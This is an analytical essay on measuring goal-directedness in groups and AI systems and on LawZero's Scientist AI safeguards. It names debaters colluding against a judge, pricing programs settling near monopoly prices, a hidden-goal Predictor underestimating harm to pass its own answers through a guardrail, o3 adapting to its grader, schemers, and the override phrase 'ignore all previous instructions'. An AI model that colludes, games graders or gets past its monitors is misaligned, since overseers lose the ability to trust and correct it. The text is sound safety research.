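Experiments on language models also suggest that groups perform well when their members both share an objective and contribute different things (Riedl, 2025, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*). Riedl had groups of models play a guessing game without communicating and with very little feedback on how the group was doing. He used information theory to test whether each group was more than a collection of separate agents, and found that the wording of the prompts could turn a collection into an integrated group. For instance, giving each model its own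 persona made the members consistently different from one another. The measure can show that a group is coordinating, but not what its goal is.

### Ruling out a group agent

It would be useful to know in advance that certain parts cannot form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call Proposition 16. It concerns a group of parts that a simple model represents as one variable, where the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. The group is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

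- **Fixed rules:** no part's rule ever responds to a change in any other rule.
- **Distinct inputs:** the translation never merges different inputs to the group, so one can always recover the detailed inputs from the simple ones.

The proof compares any two sets of rules for the rest of the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each set corresponds to some change to the detailed model. The parts keep the same rules under both changes, so they respond in the same way to any given detailed input. Each simple input stands for just one detailed input, so the group also responds in the same way to any given simple input. The two models' predictions match, so the group's rule in the simple model is the same for both sets. Since this holds for any two sets, the group's rule never changes, and the group cannot be a non-trivial agent.

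Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results could provide assurance about AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent with a goal other than informing the judge.

The first condition guarantees little, as the thermostat shows. The proposition rules out a group that adapts to new rules, but a group with fixed rules can still steer toward an outcome. One can group the gap and the heater into a single "controller" whose only input is the temperature reading. Both rules are fixed and the reading stays as it was, so the proposition correctly implies that the controller is not a non-trivial agent. The controller still brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Two debaters whose training is over could likewise have fixed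 rules and still collude, if they had learned during training to go easy on each other.

The second condition matters because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a warehouse clerk always opens the grain reserve when warned that the river is blocked, and never when warned that some carts are late. The simple model records only that a warning arrived.

| Warnings of kind 1 | Warnings of kind 2 | Clerk opens the reserve after |
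|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% of warnings |
| 10% | 90% | 10% of warnings |

The clerk has followed the same rule throughout, and only the mix of warnings has changed. In the simple model, this looks as if the clerk has switched from opening the reserve after nearly every warning to opening it after very few.

The proof of the proposition fails here, but that does not make the clerk an agent. The apparent rule changed because the inputs changed, not because opening the reserve had a different effect. If thieves emptied the reserve, so that opening it fed nobody, the clerk would still open it after every warning of kind 1. To show that a group is an agent, one has to find a specific goal that its changes in behaviour serve.

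The proposition, as Jørgensen and colleagues state it, also has a gap, because a simple model can leave variables out. Suppose the actor treats the critic's scores as an ordinary input and has the fixed rule "take the route with the higher score", while the critic still adapts to floods and buyers. If the simple model leaves out the critic, the actor has no inputs in that model, so the translation cannot merge any, and both conditions hold. Yet in the simple model the actor switches to the river when the road floods, just as an agent that wanted the payment would, even though the adapting happens in the critic, outside the group. To rely on the proposition, an auditor would also have to check that the simple model includes everything adaptive that feeds into the group.

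### Too many groups to check

In both the actor–critic system and the simulation, the researchers knew which group to examine, but an auditor with an unfamiliar world model would have to search for it. A model with 10 variables has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets, any of which might be a collective agent. Building a simple model may also require grouping the other variables, and there are 115,975 ways to divide 10 variables into non-overlapping groups. If variables can also be left out of the simple model, as the critic is, the number rises to 678,569.

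The numbers of subsets and complete divisions grow very quickly with the number of variables. With 20 variables there are about a million subsets and 52 trillion complete divisions. A computer that checked a thousand divisions a second would need more than 1,600 years to check them all, and it would also have to try different translations and goals for each division.

Proposition 16 does not shorten the search much. If three of the 10 variables have rules that respond to other rules, it can exclude at most the 127 subsets that consist entirely of the other seven, leaving at least 896. The cholesterol example suggests also merging variables only if they have the same effects, but this would exclude many real groups, because the members of a team often do different jobs.

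An auditor would probably start with groups that already have a name, such as a company, a ministry or a country, which makes the search manageable. This would have been enough for the five countries, but not for the two pricing programs that learned to charge nearly a monopoly price. Those programs belonged to competing firms, so an auditor who took each firm as a group would have tested each program separately and would not have tested the two together.

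## Measuring goal-directedness in the behaviour of the whole

An auditor who cannot check every possible group can start from what the whole system does. If a goal predicts where a region's grain goes better than a rival explanation does, that is evidence of steering, even if the auditor has not identified who or what is doing it. The auditor still has to think of the goal and choose the rival explanation, and both choices affect the result a good deal.

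### A goal or a table of reactions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining a thing by its mechanism from explaining it by its goals. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a goal does, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why a thrown stone follows a curve. For a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter explanation than a list of its numerical weights.

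*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the distinction between agents and devices into a calculation. It calls a system a "device" if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" if we describe it by a goal. A Go network with fixed weights can be an agent in this sense, although it would not adapt if the rules of Go changed.

The observer works out how probable the behaviour would be on average over many possible devices (D) and over many possible goals (G). If both kinds of explanation start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

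P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Suppose an observer treats all the merchants of a region as one system. Each week, most of their grain goes to either the eastern or the western town. The observer sorts weeks into four kinds by season and weather, and sees five weeks of each kind. Most of the grain always goes to the hungrier town, which is the same town in every week of a given kind.

A device explanation needs a table with an entry for each kind of week, and the observer must learn each entry separately. The observer gives the first week of a kind a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, then 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. For all four kinds, D is (1/6)⁴, or 1/1,296. An agent explanation needs only the right goal and one estimate of how reliably the system pursues it, so the probability of all 20 weeks under that goal is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 20/21, or 1/21. If the observer started with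 four equally likely goals and the other three fit badly, G is about 1/84. The probability of an agent is then 94%. If all 20 weeks had been of one kind, the table would have needed only one entry, and the probability would have been 20%.

The 94% probability applies to the merchants' combined behaviour, and no individual merchant has to care about hunger. The probability also depends on what the observer knows. An economist might assign half of the weight given to device explanations to the rule "grain goes where the price is higher". If the hungrier town had the higher price in all 20 weeks, that rule fits as well as the goal does, and the probability of an agent drops to 33%. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

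The method was tested on a triangle that moved through a small maze with four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly ahead.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
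| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device explanation fit better than the agent explanation until the researchers allowed goals to change occasionally. An observer who assumed a fixed goal could therefore mistake a group that changes leaders for a device.

### How far a goal beats chance

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), first turns a goal into a prediction. For a single decision, it assumes that the system picks each action with a probability proportional to

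exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is large the system nearly always picks the best action. Of all the ways to do equally well at the goal, this is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. The score uses whichever β fits the behaviour best:

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

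In this version of the mouse example, the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β predicts that 80%, so the first term averages −0.50. Guessing at random would give −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The same formula works for a group if we treat the group's arrangement as a single decision. The four drivers who choose between two roads have 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. They always all end up on road A, which is the one arrangement with the lowest value of the potential function Φ. The goal "make Φ small" therefore predicts their arrangement perfectly and gets the maximum score, ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

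The goal "make total travel time short" fits the drivers' behaviour poorly. Their total is 16 minutes, while a random arrangement would average 14. The best-fitting β is therefore negative, as if the drivers were weakly trying to lengthen their trips, and the score is 0.72. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such scores a minus sign.

MEG identifies the quantity that the drivers jointly minimise, but it does not show that the group is one agent. Each driver scores 0.69 for the goal of a quick trip, and the four scores also add up to 2.77. A dispatcher who minimised Φ would get the same result as four selfish drivers.

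MEG also gives simple devices high scores, because it compares them with chance, which is easy to beat. A thermostat that reliably moves a room towards 20 degrees scores highly, however short its rules are. An auditor might prefer this when looking for everything that steers, but it would produce many false alarms in a search for planners. Neither measure requires the system to recover from disturbances, as Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system does.

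### When nobody knows the goal

If the auditor has no particular goal in mind, MEG can search a class of utility functions and report the best score. Orseau and colleagues' method instead averages over the goals the observer has listed, so a goal missing from the list does not affect the result.

If a search for goals has too few restrictions, it will always find one that fits. The goal "have everyone on road A" predicts the drivers' arrangement as well as Φ does, and a group that always did something else would fit a goal that described that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the goal can be about a system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. They avoid this by considering only goals about other variables, such as who ends up with the cheese.

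Changing the situation also helps to tell the candidates apart. Suppose road B took 2.5 minutes instead of 4.5. Drivers who minimised Φ would put two cars on road A, drivers who minimised total travel time would put one there, and drivers who liked road A would all stay on it. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing behaviour under interventions.

In one experiment, a program crossed a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area. Widening the area from one square to four lowered the score for the true goal from 37.8 to 18.9, because a wider target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming. The score from a search over goals stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if its goal was narrower than it was.

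The search can also miss the best explanation. When the target was a single square, it returned 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true goal. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system has no goal. Computing MEG requires the auditor to know what other ways of acting would have achieved, which is easy on a grid but hard for a country.

One of their theorems makes the search for a group's goal a little easier. If the group's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, the group will seem at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, if the grain board's purchases affect next year's bread price only through this year's stocks, an auditor can look for the goal in the stocks without knowing anything about next year.

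### Language models with a stated goal

A system can fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not try very hard, and MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities for a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

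Their models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly wrong. The researchers separately had the model estimate one block's height, then used its errors to simulate how tall its towers ought to be. If random pairs of blocks averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the actual towers 16.5, the model's score would be 0.75.

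Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was only a step towards building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but models still fell short.

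The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of them. But the models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on the small task than on the large one.

The greater limitation for distributed optimisation is that someone has to state the goal. The formula could measure whether a team of AI agents makes full use of its members' skills on an assigned task, but it could not detect that a grain board has started to enlarge itself, because nobody assigned that goal.

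In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who inferred the model's goals from those moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of them.

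The researchers also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed map was right for about 70% of squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map, so many failures may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a weak goal. This evidence is only suggestive, because the real grid predicted the moves better overall than the reconstructed map did, and overwriting the internal activity changed the model's choices only when done in every layer at once.

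A group may have no such map. The grain board has an official harvest estimate, which an auditor could compare with its purchases, but a market has nothing similar.

### Information that only the group carries

Some measures quantify coordination without reference to a goal. They are based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an alarm rings when exactly one of two gates is open, and each gate is independently open half the time. If you know the state of one gate, the chance of an alarm is still 50%, but if you know both, you know whether it rings. This one bit of information, available only from both gates together, is called synergy. If the gates instead always opened and closed together, and the alarm rang exactly when they were open, you would know whether it was ringing from the state of either gate, and the information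 would be redundant.

In the guessing game that Riedl used to look for synergy, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies were told only whether the total was too high or too low, and not how many others were playing. If they all react in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so they need to react differently from one another.

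There were 200 groups in each of three conditions. In one, the copies received only instructions for the game. In another, each also received a persona. In the last, they had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. One of the tests calculates

I(group's error now; its next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group's next error)

where I stands for mutual information. A positive result means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the members' separate contributions can explain.

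Groups can seem coordinated by chance, so Riedl used several controls. One shuffled the guesses within each round, which removed any stable roles. Another shifted the guesses in time, which broke the links between agents but kept each agent's own pattern. A third compared the groups with simple programs that each searched for the target independently by halving the range.

There is evidence for synergy, but it varies with the test and the analysis. On the test above, about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, but a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant. A test on pairs of agents was significant in about 32% of groups. When Riedl divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with the simple programs, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy on the pair test. Under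 a simpler correction for trends over time, those groups were the only ones that did not show synergy.

The guesses of three agents taken together carried information about the group's next error only in groups instructed to think about others. Yet success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success without the other.

### Why coordination does not show a goal

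The two gates and the alarm have as much synergy as two parts can have about a yes-or-no outcome, but they have no goal. Riedl's groups with plain instructions also showed synergy, with little sign that the agents were working together.

Synergy can also be zero when behaviour is coordinated. The four drivers take road A every morning, and because their choices never change, they carry no information, so every measure of synergy among them is zero. Two pricing programs that held a constant high price would also show zero synergy. To detect their coordination, an auditor would have to disturb it, for instance by forcing one seller to cut its price.

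Synergy does not even show that there are several agents. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports synergy between components in the middle layers of single language models. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) adds that this synergy is absent from untrained networks, and that disabling the synergistic components harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

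Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts jointly carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This restriction is sensible, but they acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, the outcome or the timescale, so researchers have to choose them. The theory also does not settle how to calculate redundancy. With two parts there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition, and several of the proposed definitions conflict.

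Information measures are probably most useful for deciding where to look. A board of 40 officials has about a trillion possible groups but only 780 pairs, so an auditor could test the pairs, then ask which goals predict the behaviour of the pairs that stand out. But testing pairs can miss patterns that involve larger groups. If an alarm rang whenever an odd number of three gates was open, knowing the state of any two gates would not help predict whether it rang.

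### Is agency a fact about the system?

For the same merchants, the economist got 33% and the observer who knew nothing about prices got 94%. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such differences are unavoidable. They take the properties that others consider essential to agency and try to show that each depends on a frame of reference. An auditor who accepts this should record the frame with every result, including the system's boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, and trust a result more if it holds in several reasonable frames.

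*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of its examples, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that does not may wander in the same way through a grid with no cheese, and MEG gives both a score of zero. That score is reasonable for their behaviour, but it means a zero can reflect a lack of opportunity as well as a lack of desire.

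They also describe two mice that smell the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and they argue that accounting for this makes the calculation intractable. Treating the pair as one system avoids the problem because the mice's influence on each other is then part of the system. But if the mice are rivals and one of them always gets the cheese, the pair will score highly for the goal "the cheese gets eaten", even though each mouse would prefer that the other not eat it.

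On Rajcic and Søgaard's view, an auditor can use a score to predict what a system will do, but not to decide whether it is goal-directed. They recommend simulating how goal-directed behaviour arises between agents. That seems right for markets, where the interaction produces the outcome, but scores can still be useful. Once someone has fixed the frame, it is a factual question whether a goal predicts how drivers respond to a faster road.

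Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that frame-dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. They propose to look at how a system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to each input and have no memory.
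- **Class II** systems have a memory, but the rule by which they combine past and present inputs is fixed.
- **Class III** systems change that rule as a result of their own activity.

They argue that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but that this is not enough. If they are right, an auditor could rule out agency by examining how a system works, without guessing at its goals.

A system's class depends partly on how the observer describes it. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches fully on or off. Larger systems are even harder to classify. On the hillside of wild grass, an observer can treat the share of each type as a memory that a fixed rule updates, which suggests Class II, or as part of a changing rule for how the hillside responds to drought, which suggests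 Class III. The class can also depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A grain board's managers may each have fixed habits while promotions change how the board as a whole responds to shortages. Kagan and colleagues note that boundaries are fuzzy when systems contain other systems.

Their condition is also too strict for an auditor to use as a safety check, since a thermostat fails it even though it controls the temperature.

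The dispute will matter in practice if rules come to depend on such measurements. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that tests, among other things, whether an AI system keeps to a goal when someone tries to redirect it. The protocol assigns levels that are meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk. A regulator who adopted thresholds like these would have to specify what counts as one system. Otherwise a company might lower an agent's score by splitting it into an actor and a critic and submitting them separately.

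## Safeguards that do not depend on finding the agent

All the tests so far look for a goal that already exists, and they can fail if nobody thinks of the right goal or examines the right group. LawZero wants to train the Scientist AI's Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, so that a hidden goal is unlikely to form. LawZero also wants to check the likely effects of each answer before releasing it. Neither safeguard requires anyone to work out which part of the system, or of the world, is steering outcomes.

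Bengio and colleagues argue for this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes their argument as a formal one that rests on assumptions and addresses only the danger that the Predictor develops goals of its own. The argument does not cover isolated honest mistakes or people who misuse honest answers.

### Explaining people instead of imitating them

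A language model learns to continue text as its writers would. Because writers want things, the model may learn flattery, threats and self-preservation along with facts. The Scientist AI's training data instead records a merchant's letter, for example, as something the merchant wrote, and the Predictor has to explain the letter rather than continue it.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Each copy makes an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor treats it as another fact about the people who write such things. The Predictor likewise treats a command hidden in a text, such as "ignore all previous instructions", as a record that somebody wrote it, so LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* expects familiar tricks for hijacking language models to be much less effective.

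Bengio explained in his talk that the Predictor can still imitate a person if asked what that person would write next, and its answer will be roughly what a language model would produce. The safeguard also depends on starting from random weights, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate. Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune such a model only as an experiment, to see whether the method helps.

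That restriction will be expensive to keep. Training a version to rival the leading models would cost billions of dollars, according to podcast host Robert Wiblin's interview with Bengio. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview, and has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

### Accurate forecasts that steer

A forecaster can pursue a goal without ever being wrong. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly.

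Consequence invariance is meant to remove the incentive to do this. It requires that no training signal depend on the effects of the Predictor's outputs in the world. LawZero could not reward a forecast for leading to a good result, or choose between two saved versions by how well each did after release. It could still train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as it scored those forecasts using a fixed set of past data.

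A small example from the 2026 paper shows what this condition has to prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate. Suppose a forecaster publishes 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. The number will hover around 10 and return there after a disturbance. Although every forecast is accurate, the forecaster and the number together form an optimising system.

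To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues use the idea that a disinterested forecaster should treat two futures alike if the past gives no reason to distinguish them. Swapping "up" and "down" everywhere produces a mirror-image world that was just as probable beforehand, so a forecaster with no preference between the two worlds must publish mirror-image forecasts. If it gives "up" a 75% chance at −5, it must give "up" a 25% chance at 5. The forecaster that steers towards 10 fails this test because it gives "up" a 75% chance in both places. One that steers towards zero passes, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection is limited by how many such symmetries the world has.

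Consequence invariance requires only that each step of training treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. A half-trained Predictor need not be symmetric itself, since its errors will be lopsided by chance. Training could still produce a forecaster that steers towards 10, if it was equally likely to produce one that steers towards −10. Consequence invariance prevents training from favouring one target over the other, but a separate argument has to show that both forecasters are improbable.

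### Asking what each answer would lead to

The Predictor must also account for people's reactions to its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would train it on questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?", for many values of q. The Predictor treats each possible answer as an intervention from outside, so it can estimate the effects of publishing 10% or 80% without choosing between them. The researchers call answering such questions accurately an open problem. One difficulty is that only one answer is published, so nobody observes what would have happened under the others.

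Sometimes no answer would be right. Suppose the grain board imports grain if the published chance of a shortage is at least 50%, and the imports reduce the real chance to 20%. If the published chance is lower, the board does nothing and the real chance is 90%. The code around the Predictor would then publish 50%, because that answer is closest to the real chance that would result from publishing it.

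The guardrail, a check that decides whether to release an answer, relies on the same kind of question. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor's estimate is 55%. The guardrail then compares the probability of a listed harm if the user sees that figure with the probability if the system does not answer. If the first probability is 30%, as LawZero supposes, and the second is 1%, showing the figure raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. That would exceed any sensible threshold, so the system would withhold the answer.

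This helps with distributed optimisation because the guardrail's question specifies an outcome but not who might cause it. "Would publishing this forecast make a famine more likely?" covers hoarding households, merchants who hold back stock and a slow grain board, whether or not anyone has labelled them as agents. But the designers have to think of the harm beforehand. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the harms is very difficult, and they do not resolve how to do it.

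### What the theorem guarantees

The Predictor supplies the guardrail's estimates, so a Predictor with a hidden goal could approve its own harmful answers by underestimating the harm. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that does this enough to matter.

The designers first specify a harm and a limit on how far the system may raise its log-odds, compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor is "dangerous" if it would exceed that limit even with its guardrail switched on. The theorem then groups Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. The ideal answers are the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from the fixed data and a neutral starting point. The result is

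P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. The table uses invented figures and gives the number of dangerous Predictors per billion.

| Loss | Chance that training ends here | Dangerous at the start | Dangerous after training |
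|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 | 20 |
| Medium | 30% | 2 | 100 |
| Low | 60% | 0.5 | 50 |

R is 2 per billion (from the medium band) and C is 100 (from the low band), so the theorem gives a limit of 200 per billion. The actual chance is 62 per billion, which is the average of the last column weighted by where training ends. The proof uses the same average, but with each band's figure replaced by the worst case.

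The theorem assumes that C is finite and that training cannot reach any set of Predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. A finite C could still be enormous, and if it were a billion here, the limit would be 2, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows from its assumption about C by simple algebra, so the safety case depends on their separate arguments that C and R are small.

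They also offer a weaker result that does not assume C is small. With enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, so the system becomes safe if the ideal answers would be safe behind the guardrail. This result does not protect against a dangerous Predictor that appears partway through training.

### One good move in a hundred

The argument that R is small builds on Bengio's score for the game of Go. A win takes about a hundred moves, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being picked at random, so random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, or 664 bits. Bengio argues that a Predictor with a difficult hidden goal would have to choose its wrong answers as carefully as a Go player chooses moves, so such Predictors must be just as rare among all possible ones.

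The 2026 paper applies this to a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send 100 harmful messages to each, and the Predictor would have to pass all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This count does not depend on where the errors come from. A single planner hidden in the network would have to produce the 10,000 false approvals, and so would a thousand parts that steered together but had no individual goals. Unlike Proposition 16, which applies only after someone has picked out a group, the argument can be made without a list of parts, so it is one of the few safety arguments that would cover a goal distributed across a network.

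The count gives much weaker assurance when a harm requires only a few errors. If three false approvals were enough, the same calculation would give a probability of one in a million, and if any of 1,000 different sets of three would do, the probability could be as high as one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their argument to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones.

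### From rare at the start to rare after training

Go also shows why the rarity of dangerous Predictors at the start of training is not enough to rule them out. A random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of producing winning play, but researchers routinely train programs that win, because the results of earlier games indicate which changes to the program help. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet LawZero expects training to find one. The risk therefore depends on whether the training signal also leads towards dangerous Predictors.

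Consequence invariance removes the most obvious signal of that kind. This is a substantial benefit, since reinforcement learning does seem to create such goals. For example, in experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of OpenAI's o3 adapted more strongly to what they believed their grader rewarded. But a signal for accuracy might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident. Forecasting what merchants will do requires working out what they would plan, so training for accuracy probably builds some machinery for planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that this machinery would do harm only if it produced a particular pattern of errors, and that nothing in training favours that pattern.

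A more serious problem is that a network's errors are not independent. The same weights produce all its answers, so one false rule can cause thousands of mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had learned that long, friendly conversations are always harmless, and this rule alone passed all 10,000 messages, the share of dangerous Predictors would be at least 10⁻⁶, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. That is correct, but it means the figure provides almost no evidence about the real value of R.

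A more careful calculation in their appendix treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose 10,000 of a million questions matter for a certain harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if at least 2% of its total squared error falls on those 10,000. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is 1%, and by the appendix's formula the chance of reaching 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

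The result is very sensitive to how training weights the questions. If errors on the 10,000 questions get only a quarter of the weight of other errors, Predictors with the same loss can make larger errors there. The average share rises to about 4%, and almost all of these Predictors count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn about this and require training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight, but they do not calculate that minimum.

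Another counting argument in AI safety leads to the opposite conclusion, that training should usually produce schemers (AI systems that hide their motives to gain power). The reasoning is that schemers can have a wide variety of goals, while the motives of harmless systems are more constrained. An essay quoted in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* attributes this argument to a report by Joe Carlsmith and rejects it. This argument counts possible goals and the earlier one counts possible patterns of answers, but neither count shows how often training arrives at each.

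Experiments could settle some of this. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors, searching among those with similar loss for dangerous ones, and checking whether anything the training program can detect, such as the size of its corrections, helps to identify them. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small. Finding none among a thousand would show only that they are probably rarer than about one in 300, a limit far above 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

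### When a word changes its meaning

Bengio concedes that the meaning of a sentence might drift during training if nobody can check the sentence directly. For instance, "there is a grain shortage" might come to mean "officials have reported a grain shortage". The two statements are usually both true or both false, so the change would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the Predictor would underestimate the danger whenever officials hid a shortage.

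Bengio and colleagues expect the rest of the data to keep meanings from drifting. "Shortage" has to fit with statements about hunger, prices and empty warehouses in many languages, and a drifted meaning would fit them less well. The researchers propose tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and Bengio suggests checking whether an ordinary language model interprets the sentences in the same way. If a meaning remains unclear, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

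They also argue that drift is dangerous only if it is coordinated, and that coordinated drift is rare. The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful when the word that drifts appears in every safety question. If "harm" came to mean "reported harm", that single change would bias all the guardrail's estimates in the same direction, without any hidden planner. The proposed tests would be good at catching a change in one word, but worse at catching one that also affected its synonyms and translations. Such a change is likely if the network represents them all in the same way.

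### A classifier that plays chess

LawZero contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which has no preferences. But a classifier could be trained to sort chess moves into good and bad, and a few lines of code could then play whichever move it rates best. The result is a chess player, although the classifier itself is unchanged.

The classifier is still not an agent. If the code played the worst-rated move instead of the best-rated one, the ratings would stay the same and the player would lose. A chess agent that wanted to win would start giving good moves bad ratings. LawZero's distinction is therefore real and matters for safety because people can redirect or unplug a classifier without it resisting.

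But it does not protect against the complete player, which may beat anyone. Consequence invariance would not prevent this, because the classifier can learn which moves win from records of other people's games. In his talk, Bengio accepted that one can turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal. He answered that people would control this agency, and that the problem is agency nobody chose.

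### Honest answers inside a larger system

The guarantees in the 2026 paper do not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system, and LawZero plans to build one. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that one can ask an honest predictor how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then use the answers to decide what to do. He expects similar mathematics to give guarantees for an agent trained in a modified way, but the theorem published in July covers only a single Predictor.

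With one user and one program, the goal would at least be written down where an auditor could read it, which is clearly better than having it hidden in a network's weights. A written goal helps less when many people use the Predictor, because an outcome can then depend on all their goals together.

Suppose the two sellers from the pricing experiments both use the Predictor to estimate their earnings over ten rounds at different prices. At the usual high price, each earns 0.32 a round, or 3.2 in total. If a seller undercuts its rival and the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the seller earns about 0.36 in the first round and 0.22 in each of the other nine, or about 2.3 in total. Both sellers receive these honest predictions and keep their prices high.

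Customers then pay nearly a monopoly price, although every answer was true and neither seller asked for help with a cartel. The guardrail would intervene only if its designers had listed high prices as a harm and it took into account what the system was telling the other seller. If the sellers used separate Predictors, the theorem would not apply, because Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between Predictors to future work.

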